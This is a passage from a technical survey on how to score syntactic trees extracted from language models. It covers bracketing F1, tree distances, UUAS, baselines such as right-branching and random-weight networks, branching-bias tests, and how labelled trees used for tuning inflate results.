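For a single sentence, the distance gives no information beyond F1 once the sizes of the trees are known. As expected, *Empirical Evaluation of Tree distances for Parser Evaluation* (2014) reports high correlations between the two. Like F1, the distance can overstate disagreement when the reference tree is flat. *On the accuracy of language trees* (2011) compared computed family trees of languages with an expert classification, and the standard distance overstated the disagreement wherever the experts had left a group undivided.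 A generalised version of the distance removed this bias, much as the non-crossing rule does for sentences.

Tree edit distance is the smallest number of node deletions, insertions and relabellings that turns one tree into the other. Induced phrases have no labels, so the investigator has to give them all the same label. In the cat sentence, deleting [old cat] turns the extracted tree into the reference. The right-branching tree needs two deletions and one insertion.

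| | Extracted tree | Right-branching tree |
|---|---|---|
| Bracketing F1, without the whole sentence | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Bracketing F1, with the whole sentence | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Non-crossing F1 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Robinson-Foulds distance | 1 | 3 |
| Tree edit distance | 1 | 3 |

The two distances differ when a tree has one item at the wrong height, because moving an item changes the contents of every phrase between its old and new positions. In an example from Emms, a parser attaches one item several levels too high. Phrase matching counts six errors and gives an F1 of 0.25, while tree edit distance counts two, a deletion and an insertion, and gives a similarity of 0.75. *Spectral cluster supertree*, a study of evolutionary trees, gives an extreme example in which moving a single leaf to the root makes the Robinson-Foulds distance as large as possible.

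Edit distance seems fairer to a parser that makes one such mistake. But it can score induced trees too highly, because without labels the algorithm can pair phrases that have few words in common.

### Recall by category

Two very different sets of trees can have the same F1. On the Penn Treebank test set, Kim and colleagues got 39.4 from their best attention head in the medium-sized GPT-2, and right-branching trees also got 39.4. The share of reference phrases recovered in each category shows how little the two have in common:

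| | GPT-2 medium | Right-branching |
|---|---|---|
| Noun phrases | 51% | 24% |
| Prepositional phrases | 67% | 42% |
| Verb phrases | 21% | 71% |
| Subordinate clauses | 41% | 68% |

English verb phrases and subordinate clauses often run to the end of the sentence, so a right-branching tree, in which every phrase does, recovers many of them. The GPT-2 trees do better on shorter units. Only recall can be computed by category, because the labels come from the reference tree. Precision for noun phrases, for example, would require counting the wrong noun phrases in the induced tree, whose phrases have no labels.

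F1 also assumes that each sentence has one correct tree. For an ambiguous sentence such as "I shot an elephant in my pajamas", an induced tree loses points if it represents a valid reading other than the reference tree's. *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026) therefore treats F1 as a lower bound. Its main score is the share of sentences whose induced tree is valid under the grammar, and it separately reports the share whose tree matches the reference. This is possible because the sentences come from a known grammar and are short enough for a program to list every binary tree, whereas a treebank normally supplies only one tree per sentence.

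### Scoring dependency trees

The standard metric for dependency trees is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of reference edges that the induced tree recovers. "Undirected" means a link between *old* and *cat* counts as correct if the reference tree also has it, regardless of which word depends on the other. Both trees have one fewer edge than there are words, so precision and recall are equal.

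A tree built without any syntactic information can still have a high UUAS. In the cat sentence, linking each word to the next gives a UUAS of 0.75. This misses only *the*–*cat*, the one edge in the reference tree that joins words that aren't adjacent.

An overall UUAS can come largely from short, easy links. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* breaks the score down by grammatical relation, using trained probes on five models. The probes were best at recovering relations such as fixed multiword expressions and passive auxiliaries, and worst at recovering those that join two clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". A relation's frequency in the corpus did not explain the difference. Averaged across relations, recovery fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off.

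Hewitt and Manning introduced a second metric, the rank correlation between the predicted distances and the distances in the reference tree. It covers every pair of words, including pairs not joined by an edge. A perfect ordering of the pairs scores 1. The chain of neighbours scores 0.77 on the cat sentence, since words far apart in the sentence also tend to be far apart in the tree.

A model can do well on one of these metrics and less well on the other. Suppose the predicted distance is 1 for each of the four linked pairs and 2 for every other pair. The minimum spanning tree then matches the reference tree, so UUAS is 1.0. But the rank correlation is only 0.91, because the prediction gives the same distance to pairs two edges apart and pairs three edges apart.

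Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, also found that UUAS and rank correlation favored different methods when applied to multilingual BERT. They compared the structural probe, which learns to predict distances, with a simple parser that has the same parameters but learns to predict trees. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, including English, where it led by 11.1 points, but the probe had the higher rank correlation in all nine. When they recomputed the distances from the predicted trees, the average difference in correlation shrank to 0.0006.

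Each method did best on the metric closest to its training, which did not surprise Hall Maudslay and colleagues. Goodman had likewise found that each parsing algorithm did best on the criterion it was designed to maximise. The BERT comparison used the same hidden states throughout, so the choice of metric alone determined which method seemed to find more syntax in the model. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommend UUAS, which is better understood, and say that anyone who proposes a new metric should justify it.

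### Averages, punctuation and sentence length

Published F1 scores also depend on choices unrelated to the model. Li, Cao and colleagues (2020) systematically varied several of these choices in *An Empirical Comparison of Unsupervised Constituency Parsing Methods* and found that versions of F1 could differ by more than 20 points on the same output.

The score for a test set depends on how F1 is averaged. Suppose the set contains the cat sentence and a 20-word sentence whose reference tree has 12 phrases and whose induced tree has 18, with 3 in common. The F1 scores are 0.80 and 0.20, so the sentence-level average is 0.50. Corpus-level F1 pools the phrases from both sentences first and gives 2 × 5 / 35 = 0.29, because most of the phrases come from the long sentence. Papers call these "macro" and "micro" averages, but Emms uses the two terms the opposite way from Li, Cao and colleagues.

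Punctuation can affect the score even more. On English test sentences of all lengths, the right-branching tree had a corpus-level F1 of 35.9 without punctuation and 0.07 with it. Every phrase in a right-branching tree runs to the end of the sentence, so a final full stop turns [chased mice] into [chased mice .], which no longer matches the phrase in the reference tree. When Li, Cao and colleagues moved the final mark to the top of the tree and attached the others higher up, the score rose back to 35.5.

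*Improved Latent Tree Induction with Distant Supervision via Span Constraints* (2021) argues for removing punctuation when a parser has had no labelled training. Where a comma attaches in the Penn Treebank depends largely on the treebank's guidelines, which such a parser has had no chance to learn.

Short sentences are easier because they have fewer possible trees. The right-branching tree scored 51.4 on English sentences of up to ten words. Kim and colleagues saw a similar effect on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing inference, where right-branching trees scored above 50. They attributed this mainly to MNLI's shorter sentences and to their removal of punctuation, which earlier work on MNLI had kept.

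The MNLI reference trees come from a parser rather than from human annotators, as do the reference trees that Mareček and Rosa got by running the Stanford parser on their test sentences. A score against such trees partly measures agreement with the parser's mistakes and with the style of the treebank it was trained on. Mareček and Rosa report scores of about 33 for English and 43 for German for their induced trees, and they attribute the gap mostly to the English parses being more strongly right-branching.

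Including one-word phrases in the reference tree can change the score. On a corpus of air-travel queries, Klein and Manning's method scored 51.2 with evalb, the standard PARSEVAL program, and 63.3 after they removed phrases with a single part from the reference.

Supervised parsing largely escaped these problems because researchers shared evalb and the file that fixes its settings, as *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018) points out. Work on unsupervised trees has been less uniform:

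- *Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests* (2020) uses sentence-level F1 and leaves out punctuation and whole sentences. Its parser averaged 62.8 over four runs, with a best run of 65.9, so it also matters which of these a later paper quotes.
- *Cascading and Direct Approaches to Unsupervised Constituency Parsing on Spoken Sentences* (2023) uses corpus-level F1 and counts whole sentences, for comparability with an earlier system.
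- *Unsupervised Latent Tree Induction with Deep Inside-Outside Recursive Autoencoders* (2019) lists different settings for different parts of the same treebank. For the full test set it keeps punctuation, makes the reference binary and counts whole sentences. For the sets limited to 10 or 40 words it does none of these.

### The 2020 comparison

Li, Cao and colleagues then ran five methods under the same settings, without tuning any of them on labelled trees. Two methods dated from 2002 and 2007, and the other three were neural networks from 2018 and 2019. The test languages were English, which branches mostly to the right, and Japanese, which branches mostly to the left.

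They found no clear advantage for the recent methods. Each of the five methods scored highest in at least one English setting. On English sentences of all lengths without punctuation, the best corpus-level score was 49.5, from Klein and Manning's 2002 method trained on short sentences. The best neural score was 46.3, from a network called DIORA. In Japanese, DIORA scored highest in most settings, but its best score on all sentences was only 29.9, where binary trees can score at most 64.4.

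The comparison was slightly uneven. The 2002 method read part-of-speech tags from the treebank, and without them one of its evalb scores fell from 70.1 to 57.3. DIORA started from word vectors trained on other text. The neural methods may also have had too little data and tuning time. None of the five methods extracted trees from an existing Transformer, so the results don't rank the methods in this field. They show that apparent progress can depend on the test conditions, and that a method can do well in English partly because its trees tend to branch to the right. One of the networks, PRPN, lost more than 10 points when the researchers reversed that bias.

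They recommend evalb for future work because everyone can run the same program, which would make scores comparable. However, evalb counts each whole sentence as a phrase, which inflates low scores. On short Japanese sentences, the right-branching tree scored 23.7 with evalb but 1.4 with corpus-level F1 that excluded trivial phrases.

### When the ranking changes

Different scoring conventions wouldn't matter much if they all ranked methods in the same order, and sometimes they nearly do. Emms ranked six versions of well-known supervised parsers by F1 and by tree edit distance, and only one pair changed places. Those two parsers were less than 0.1 points apart on either metric, and switching between corpus-level and sentence-level averages could also swap them.

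Rehbein and van Genabith's *Evaluating Evaluation Measures* (2007) reports a much larger reversal. They trained the same parser on each of two German newspaper treebanks, TIGER, which is flat, and TüBa-D/Z, which has more than twice as many phrases per word. PARSEVAL precision was 81.2 for TIGER and 87.2 for TüBa-D/Z. After they converted the same parses into dependencies, TIGER scored higher, 85.8 to 78.6.

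They traced the reversal to the number of phrases. The parser made the same mistake in two sentences of similar length, attaching a prepositional phrase in the wrong place. It matched 4 of 5 reference phrases in the TIGER sentence (80% recall) and 12 of 14 in the other (86%), while the dependency score was 88.9% for both. A language may therefore get a higher F1 than another only because its treebank has more phrases per sentence.

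### Which scores to report together

For constituency trees, exact F1 is best reported with non-crossing precision and the highest F1 that binary trees can reach. If F1 is low but non-crossing precision is high, few induced phrases cross those in the reference, and the induced trees mostly add detail that the annotators left out. If both are low, the trees contradict the reference. Non-crossing precision is too lenient to use alone, and F1 can't distinguish an extra phrase from a contradictory one. Recall by category shows which kinds of phrase contribute to the score. Robinson-Foulds distance can be left out, but tree edit distance is worth adding if many errors come from attaching one item at the wrong height.

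For dependency trees, the main score should be UUAS, broken down by relation and by the distance between the linked words to show how much of the score comes from links between adjacent words. The rank correlation is worth adding when the claim is about distances between hidden states, as Hewitt and Manning's is.

Every score should be reported with its settings: the type of average, how punctuation and whole-sentence spans are treated, the range of sentence lengths, the source of the reference trees, and whether the score is a mean or the best of several runs. Publishing the induced trees would be better still. *Improved Latent Tree Induction with Distant Supervision via Span Constraints* mentions a 2021 system whose developers used a slightly different evaluation and did not share their trees, so other researchers cannot rescore them.

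## What score would a model with no learned syntax get?

Even a binary tree built without any information about the sentence is likely to share some phrases with the reference tree. Researchers therefore compare induced trees with baselines, which are trees built without learned syntax. Each baseline represents a different explanation of why a tree might resemble the reference, and scoring higher than a baseline counts against that explanation only.

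### Trees that ignore the words

One way a model with no learned syntax can score above zero is by luck. *The old cat chased mice* has 14 binary trees. Two of them contain both reference phrases and reach the maximum F1 of 0.80, five contain one phrase and score 0.40, and seven contain neither and score zero. A tree chosen uniformly at random would therefore score 0.26 on average.

However, there is more than one way to pick a random tree. Running the cutting procedure on random distances produces [the old cat] as a phrase one time in three and [chased mice] one time in two, which gives an average F1 of 0.33. The procedure makes some tree shapes more likely than others, so a fair baseline has to use the same procedure as the extraction method.

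A balanced tree splits each span of words as close to the middle as possible. If the left half gets the extra word, the balanced tree for the cat sentence contains both reference phrases and scores 0.80. The tree that several extraction methods produced has the same score, so their result on this sentence isn't evidence that they found anything.

Left-branching and right-branching trees show what a fixed bias toward one direction would score. Both score 0.40 on the cat sentence, but the right-branching tree usually scores higher in English. In *mice feared the old cat*, the reference phrases are [feared the old cat] and [the old cat]. The right-branching tree contains both and scores 0.80, while the left-branching tree contains neither.

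### The same network with random weights

A network's architecture might also produce tree-like patterns without any training. To check this, researchers give the same architecture random weights and extract trees from it in the same way.

Kim and colleagues did this with XLNet-base, a 2019 Transformer that learns by predicting words in varying orders. The table gives their F1 scores on the Penn Treebank test set, and the share of reference phrases recovered in four categories:

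| | F1 | Noun phrases | Verb phrases | Prepositional phrases | Subordinate clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random trees | 18.1 | 23% | 12% | 18% | 8% |
| Balanced trees | 18.5 | 27% | 8% | 18% | 7% |
| Left-branching trees | 8.7 | 11% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Right-branching trees | 39.4 | 24% | 71% | 42% | 68% |
| Random-weight XLNet, hidden states | 19.6 | 26% | 12% | 20% | 9% |
| Random-weight XLNet, attention | 20.1 | 25% | 14% | 19% | 11% |
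| Trained XLNet | 40.1 | 56% | 26% | 38% | 35% |
| Trained XLNet with added right-branching bias | 48.3 | 53% | 50% | 58% | 62% |

XLNet with random weights scores about as well as random trees, and training roughly doubles its score. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the trained model, because Kim and colleagues used labelled trees to choose its best combination of layer, head and measure, but averaged the random network's scores over five initialisations and all the distance measures.

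The right-branching tree, which ignores the words in the sentence, is much harder to beat on F1 alone. XLNet, the best of the eight trained language models, leads it by only 0.7 points. The other seven scored between 32.4 and 39.4, and none of them beat it.

As with GPT-2, XLNet's average score is similar to that of right-branching trees, but the scores for individual phrase types differ widely. XLNet recovers more noun phrases (56%, compared with 24% for right-branching trees) and more adverb phrases, such as "two years ago" (68%, compared with 38%), but far fewer verb phrases (26%, compared with 71%).

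The added right-branching bias corrects much of the weakness on long phrases. Verb phrase recall rises from 26% to 50% and subordinate clause recall from 35% to 62%, while noun phrase recall falls by only three points. Kim and colleagues infer that the models don't properly capture the right-branching nature of English, at least as their method measures it. The combined score of 48.3 is well above that of either the model or the right-branching tree alone, which suggests that the two contribute different information. The paper doesn't report a score for a random-weight XLNet with the same bias, which would have been a useful comparison.

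A random network's score also depends on how much the extraction method can learn. When Kim and colleagues replaced the fixed distance measures with a linear layer trained on treebank trees, XLNet with random weights scored 41.2, higher than the trained XLNet scored without the linear layer. With the linear layer, the trained XLNet scored between 58.0 and 65.1, depending on which XLNet layer they used.

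### Translation models in three languages

Mareček and Rosa compared their trees with trees from a random-weight version of their translation model and with left-aligned and right-aligned balanced trees. The F1 scores below use the non-crossing rule, and each range for trained models covers two models that translate into different languages.

| Source language | Balanced, left | Balanced, right | Random weights | Trained |
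|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 23.8 | 26.8 | 22.3 | 32.6–32.8 |
| German | 32.0 | 34.8 | 29.3 | 42.6–43.6 |
| French | 28.5 | 31.3 | 25.3 | 41.9–44.2 |

The trained models beat the best baseline by about 6 points in English and up to 13 in French. The comparison with random weights is cleaner than in the XLNet study, because these scores use every attention head and were not tuned on labelled trees. This comparison is good evidence that training made the attention patterns more phrase-like.

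In all three languages, the random-weight model scored lower than both kinds of balanced tree. Comparing the trained models only with random weights would therefore overestimate their lead over a simple rule. The study has no ordinary right-branching baseline, which matters most for English, where the reference trees are the most right-branching. The balanced baselines are a more demanding test in German and French, where the reference trees are flatter.

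### Chains and perturbed masking

For dependency trees, the counterpart of the right-branching tree is the right chain, in which each word depends on the next one. Wu and colleagues compared it with trees they built from BERT by perturbed masking, which measures how much blanking out one word affects another. On 1,000 English sentences, they measured the share of words that each method attached to the correct head. They gave every method the correct root.

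| | Correct heads |
|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 10.2% |
| Left chain | 10.7% |
| Right chain | 35.0% |
| BERT, Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm | 33.2% |
| BERT, Eisner's algorithm | 41.7% |

BERT beats its random-weight version by more than 30 points when Eisner's algorithm builds the tree, but it beats the right chain by only 6.7. The same impact scores give trees slightly worse than the chain when the Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm builds them, so some of BERT's lead over the chain depends on the choice of algorithm. Wu and colleagues concluded that the relations BERT had learned were mostly simple and local. BERT's lead over the chain grows to 12.2 points when the direction of each link is ignored, which suggests that BERT often links the right words but in the wrong direction.

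*What does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?* (Buder-Gröndahl, 2024) repeated the experiment and examined the errors. Of 21,047 words and punctuation marks, 58% had a different head in the BERT tree than in the Universal Dependencies treebank, which is the error rate corresponding to the 41.7% result. In 35% of the mismatches, the BERT tree attached the word directly to the root of the sentence, which is usually the main verb. For example, in "I don't know why I chose her", it attached "why" to "know" instead of "chose".

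The errors were concentrated in embedded clauses. Main-clause subjects had the wrong head 24% of the time, compared with 81% for relative-clause subjects. Some mismatches only reflect different conventions, such as whether a preposition depends on its noun or the noun on the preposition. But Buder-Gröndahl points out that no mainstream theory of grammar attaches the subject of an embedded clause to the main verb.

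Local attachment doesn't explain these results. The average distance between a word and its head was slightly larger in the BERT trees (3.66 words) than in the treebank (3.52). The BERT trees don't just follow the right chain either, since many of the wrong links go to a head on the left. Buder-Gröndahl suggests that the main verb has a strong influence because it helps BERT predict many of the blanked-out words.

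The original comparison lacks a baseline tree that attaches every word directly to the root. This tree would get two of the four edges right in the cat sentence. Because the extraction algorithm receives the correct root, a general tendency to link words to the main verb could raise a model's score even if the model had learned nothing about how the other words relate.

Wu and colleagues also built constituency trees, which scored 42.1 on the Penn Treebank test set, compared with 39.8 for right-branching trees. On sentences of up to ten words, they led by only 1.3 points, and the trees that Niu and colleagues built by giving the same parser random vectors scored nearly as well. Wu and colleagues found that BERT recovered 51.9% of subordinate clauses, far more than a network designed to build trees, and suggested that BERT's training on long passages might be the reason. But right-branching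 trees recover 68.8%, so the parser's bias toward right-branching trees may be enough to explain BERT's result.

### Reversing the language

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models*, proposed a way to measure such a lean. They reverse the word order of every sentence and flip the reference trees to match, so that a right-branching language becomes a left-branching one. The branching gap is

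*B* = *m*(*t*, *g*) − *m*(*t*′, *g*′)

where *m* is a metric such as F1, *t* and *g* are the induced and reference trees for the original language, and *t*′ and *g*′ are those for the reversed language. *Mice feared the old cat* becomes *cat old the feared mice*, and its reference phrases become [cat old the feared] and [cat old the]. A right-branching tree scores 0.80 on the original and zero on the reversal, a gap of 0.80. A method with no preference should do about equally well on both.

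A model trained on ordinary English can't process reversed English properly, so Li, Liu and colleagues trained separate models for each direction. They used a million lines of Wikipedia and the training part of the Penn Treebank. These are the corpus-level F1 scores for three extraction methods:

| Extraction method | Model | English | Reversed English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of shared attention | BERT | 27.8 | 29.6 | −1.8 |
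| Runs of shared attention | GPT-2 | 27.9 | 23.5 | +4.4 |
| Gaps between neighbouring words | BERT | 24.9 | 25.2 | −0.3 |
| Gaps between neighbouring words | GPT-2 | 31.1 | 36.3 | −5.2 |
| Perturbed masking and its parser | BERT | 35.8 | 19.5 | +16.3 |
| Perturbed masking and its parser | GPT-2 | 32.4 | 22.0 | +10.4 |
| Right-branching tree | none | 35.8 | 10.4 | +25.4 |

BERT with perturbed masking has the best English score of the six combinations, but that score is the same as the right-branching tree's, and its score on reversed English is the worst of the six.

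A gap could come from the parser, the kind of information it receives, or the trained model. Li, Liu and colleagues replaced one part at a time with random numbers to separate these causes.

The parsers were first tested on random scores, without input from any model. The procedure that cuts at the largest distance had a gap of only 0.03 points between English and reversed English, and the parser for runs of shared attention had a gap of −0.08. The parser used with perturbed masking had a gap of 10.7, scoring 26.1 on English and 15.4 on reversed English. A parser from an early tree-building network had a smaller gap of 3.2.

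The sign of the gap depends on the language. The perturbed masking parser had a gap of 10.4 in Chinese but −8.1 in German, where the reference trees lean to the left. The parser preferred right-leaning trees in all three languages, which lowered its score in German. The review *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) finds that research on syntax in Transformers focuses too much on English and on BERT. This focus makes it easy to mistake a right-leaning bias for knowledge of grammar.

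A parser with a gap near zero can still be biased in other ways. The parser for runs of shared attention scored about 21.4 on random numbers in both directions, compared with 18.3 for random trees. Li, Liu and colleagues suspect that it prefers balanced trees. Reversing a balanced tree gives another balanced tree, so this test can't detect that preference.

Next they tested the parser's input by feeding random hidden states and random attention weights to the cutting procedure, which has no branching bias of its own. With hidden states and two-way attention, the scores on English and reversed English differed by at most 0.1 points. Left-to-right attention, as in GPT-2, scored 20.4 on English and 13.2 on reversed English, a gap of 7.3. This fits the earlier example, in which evenly spread attention produced a right-branching tree.

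So a random-weight XLNet isn't quite the right baseline for GPT-2, although Kim and colleagues used it for all their models. But on English, random left-to-right attention scored only about two points more than random two-way attention, which is far too little to explain GPT-2's scores of 37.1 and 39.4 in their study.

Finally, they tested the trained models' hidden states with the cutting procedure. The gap was −0.3 for BERT, −2.2 for GPT-2 and +2.5 for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. GPT-2's scores could vary by around 1.5 points between training runs with different random starting points, so the gaps for GPT-2 and the LSTM may be mostly noise.

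These results don't explain everything in the table. BERT's gap of 16.3 with perturbed masking is larger than the parser's gap of 10.7, and the experiments don't show why. GPT-2's gap of −5.2 is in the opposite direction to the bias of random left-to-right attention, so training must have changed the pattern.

Ishii and Miyao (2023), in *Tree-shape Uncertainty for Analyzing the Inherent Branching Bias of Unsupervised Parsing Models*, object that the reversal test relies too heavily on the reference trees. Different grammars can generate the same strings. For example, a left-branching grammar and an equally simple right-branching one can both generate the language *ab*, *abb*, *abbb* and so on. If a parser trained on those strings builds right-branching trees, its trees are consistent with the text, but a left-branching reference tree would make the parser look biased.

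Their alternative needs no reference trees. They take a set of sentences and add a copy in which the word order is reversed and each word is replaced by its partner from a fixed list of pairs. Any grammar that could produce the combined text has a mirror image that is equally complex and could produce it just as well. The text therefore gives no reason to prefer left- or right-branching trees, and any consistent lean must come from the parser. They trained three tree-building networks on such texts, with 15 random starting points for each text. DIORA showed almost no lean, and PRPN always leaned right. URNNG leaned strongly right on one set of short sentences and left on a set of longer ones, which suggests that its bias depends on features of the data such as sentence length.

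The objection mainly affects the comparison of trained models. In the other two tests the scores are random, so learning from the text can't have produced the gap. The size of each gap still depends on the reference trees, as the German results show. Ishii and Miyao also acknowledge that the branching bias a parser shows on their artificial texts may not carry over to natural ones.

### A significance test with random networks

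*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the random-weight comparison into a formal test. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for making many comparisons. An interpretability method has a similar problem if it finds an explanation in a network that has learned nothing.

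The test has three steps:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score, *T*.
2. Apply the same method to *B* randomised versions of the network and record their scores.
3. Calculate *p* = (1 + the number of randomised scores that are at least *T*) / (*B* + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. With *B* random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/(*B* + 1), so reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes at least 19. With the five initialisations in the XLNet study, *p* could not fall below 1/6. A difference of 20 points leaves little practical doubt, but smaller differences need more random networks. For tree induction, the investigator would also have to repeat the search for the best layer and head in every random network.

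The paper applies the test to trained probes, with 100 random networks in each case. The first probes used BERT's hidden states to predict whether a film review was positive or negative. Probes on trained BERT did far better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer.

The second set of probes predicted each word's part of speech. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat guessing. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information. Many words have only one common part of speech, so a probe can do well by identifying the word, and random layers preserve much of the information needed to do that.

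The trained model did pass in the third experiment. The probes used Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the randomised networks kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent words before the first layer), and only the layers above them were random. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after random layers, whereas trained layers slightly improved on the embeddings. The difference between trained and random layers was clearly significant by the final layers.

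### Random layers above trained embeddings

Comparing the trained model with a network whose weights are all random shows what training contributed in total. If the random network keeps the trained embeddings, the comparison shows what the layers add to information about individual words.

Trained embeddings might place determiners such as *the* and *a* close together, and nouns in another region. Distances between neighbouring words would then reflect their parts of speech, and a tree built from those distances could find some phrases even if no layer had combined any words. The random-weight XLNet doesn't test for this because its embeddings were random too, so its low score doesn't show how much of the trained model's lead comes from information about individual words.

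*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of network to check sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting hidden states into features that people can interpret. A common quality score measures how well a language model can recognise where a feature is active from a short description of it. In many settings, random networks with or without trained embeddings scored about as well as trained networks. The score fell close to chance only when every occurrence of a word got a fresh random vector.

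In random networks, the features tended to respond to one specific word or word piece, while in trained networks they became less tied to specific words in later layers. The usual score did not reflect this difference. Tree scores like those in the XLNet study do separate trained from random networks, but we know that only because someone ran the comparison.

Heap and colleagues also found that random weights with the same average and spread as the trained weights gave results closer to the trained model's than its starting weights did. Researchers who report a "random" baseline should therefore say how they set the weights.

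### What each comparison supports

| Comparison | What a clear win supports |
|---|---|
| Random and balanced trees | The match is better than luck or even-sized groups would give |
| Left-branching and right-branching trees | A fixed lean in one direction doesn't explain the score |
| Same architecture with random weights | Training produced the match, not the architecture or the extraction method alone |
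| Random layers above trained embeddings | The trained layers add to what individual words already reveal |
| Original and reversed language, with similar scores | The method doesn't depend on the direction in which the language branches |

None of these comparisons rules out the word-pair counts described earlier, which can group words correctly without building phrases. A model learns these counts during training, so a random network doesn't have them. The groupings they produce also vary from sentence to sentence, unlike those of a fixed tree.

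Most of the models in the XLNet study scored higher than random weights but lower than the right-branching tree. BERT-base scored 32.4, about 12 points more than the random-weight XLNet and 7 fewer than the right-branching tree. The right-branching tree is identical for all sentences of the same length, so it carries no information about any particular sentence, and its higher score doesn't show that BERT learned no syntax. BERT's trees must vary with the words, since they recovered 42% of noun phrases and 63% of adverb phrases, compared with 24% and 38% for right-branching trees. They mainly miss the long phrases that a right-branching tree includes automatically.

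Results on reversed English support this reading. With the cutting procedure, BERT averages 25.1 over normal and reversed English, compared with 23.1 for right-branching trees and 18.3 for random ones. The advantage is modest, and a model that had learned only which way its language branches could score 35.8 in both directions. Noun-phrase recall is therefore better evidence than the overall score, since neither a bias toward one branching direction nor a random network recovers much more than a quarter of noun phrases.

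## How much of the tree is supplied by the labels used to find it?

Most methods that build trees without training still use labelled trees, usually to choose which part of the model to look at. Probes use labels more heavily, because they are trained on thousands of labelled trees to read out the structure. The more a method relies on labels, the weaker its score is as evidence about the model.

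### Choosing the best of 348 trees

Kim and colleagues train nothing in their main method, but they have to choose among 348 combinations of layer, head and distance measure for a 12-layer model, and 888 for a 24-layer one. They scored every combination on the validation section of the Penn Treebank, kept the best, and ran it on the test section. They then repeated the search on the MNLI sentences. These are some of the winners:

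| Model | Best on the Penn Treebank | Best on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Layer 9, average of heads | Layer 9, head 10 |
| GPT-2 | Layer 9, head 1 | Layer 1, head 10 |
| GPT-2 medium | Layer 10, head 13 | Layer 3, head 12 |
| RoBERTa-large | Layer 14, head 5 | Layer 3, head 6 |
| XLNet-base | Layer 9, average of heads | Layer 1, head 6 |

None of the eight models had the same best combination on both datasets, and only the two versions of BERT had the same best layer. Still, a combination chosen on one dataset can do almost as well on the other. XLNet's best combination on the Penn Treebank scored 39.2 on MNLI, where XLNet's highest score was 39.3. Several parts of the model seem to give trees of about the same quality, and small differences between datasets decide which scores highest. These results support the claim that XLNet yields trees of this quality, but not the claim that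 it represents syntax in one particular head.

The data used for the search can also affect what kind of tree it selects. The trees selected from GPT-2 medium on the Penn Treebank recovered 51% of noun phrases and 21% of verb phrases. Those selected on MNLI recovered 32% of its noun phrases and 61% of its verb phrases, much closer to the 28% and 75% that right-branching trees recover. Right-branching trees do very well on MNLI's short sentences, so a search for the highest F1 there will tend to find a head whose trees mostly branch right.

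Searching through many combinations raises the best score even if none of them contains any syntax. Suppose 348 useless combinations all have a true score of 20, but each measured score is off by a random amount, typically about one point. The highest measured score will then be about 23. If the investigator tests each combination separately at the usual 5% threshold, about 17 will look significant. Real combinations overlap, so they amount to fewer than 348 independent tries, but the same problem remains, and it once made a dead salmon appear to show brain activity in an fMRI study.

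Scoring the winning combination on new sentences removes this kind of luck, because random errors don't repeat. Kim and colleagues did this, so XLNet's 40.1 is a fair estimate for the combination they chose. New sentences don't help if a combination scores well for a stable but irrelevant reason. For example, a head that always produces right-branching trees will win on the validation set and do just as well on the test set. To guard against this, the investigator can run the same search on random networks, or fix the layer, head and measure before looking at any reference trees. Li and colleagues show one way to choose heads without labels, which is to rank them by their attention patterns.

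Using the labels to pick one of 348 options adds at most log₂ 348 ≈ 8.4 bits of information from them to the result. That is enough to select a branching direction but far too little to specify a grammar.

### Training a parser on the same labels

*On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing* (Shi, Livescu and Gimpel, 2020) covers networks that learn to build trees from raw text. Developers of these networks often used all 1,700 trees in the Penn Treebank's validation section to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Shi and colleagues asked what would happen if they trained an ordinary parser directly on those trees.

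They gave an existing supervised parser 15, 55 or 1,700 labelled trees, always holding some back for validation. With 15, it trained on ten and used five to check its progress. They tuned four unsupervised parsers on the same trees. These are the F1 scores on the test set:

| Labelled trees available | ON-LSTM | DIORA | PRPN | Compound PCFG | Supervised parser | Supervised parser with two additions |
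|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 46.6 | 42.4 | 39.2 | – | – |
| 15 | 51.5 | 47.7 | 44.6 | 39.2 | 42.1 | 53.4 |
| 55 | 51.1 | 47.6 | 44.7 | 39.2 | 55.5 | 61.2 |
| 1,700 | 52.0 | 48.0 | 44.9 | 39.2 | 81.2 | 85.1 |

The supervised parser can be extended in two ways. The first creates more training sentences by swapping phrases between the labelled ones, whether or not the result is grammatical. The second retrains the parser several times on its own output. With both additions, the parser beats every unsupervised parser using only 15 labelled trees. Even without them, it leads by 29 points when trained on all 1,700.

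Labelled trees can raise a model's score even when they are used only for tuning. ON-LSTM never trained on them, but tuning it with 15 labelled trees raised its score by 12.5 points and moved it from last to first among the four. Using 1,700 trees instead of 15 added only another half point.

The comparison favours the supervised parser in some ways. Its word vectors came from a language model trained on the treebank's text, so it had more information than the ten trees provided. It could also leave a phrase like [the old cat] flat, as the treebank does. Shi and colleagues point out that an unsupervised parser may produce good trees that follow different conventions from the treebank's, whereas a parser trained on labelled examples learns the treebank's conventions as well as grammar.

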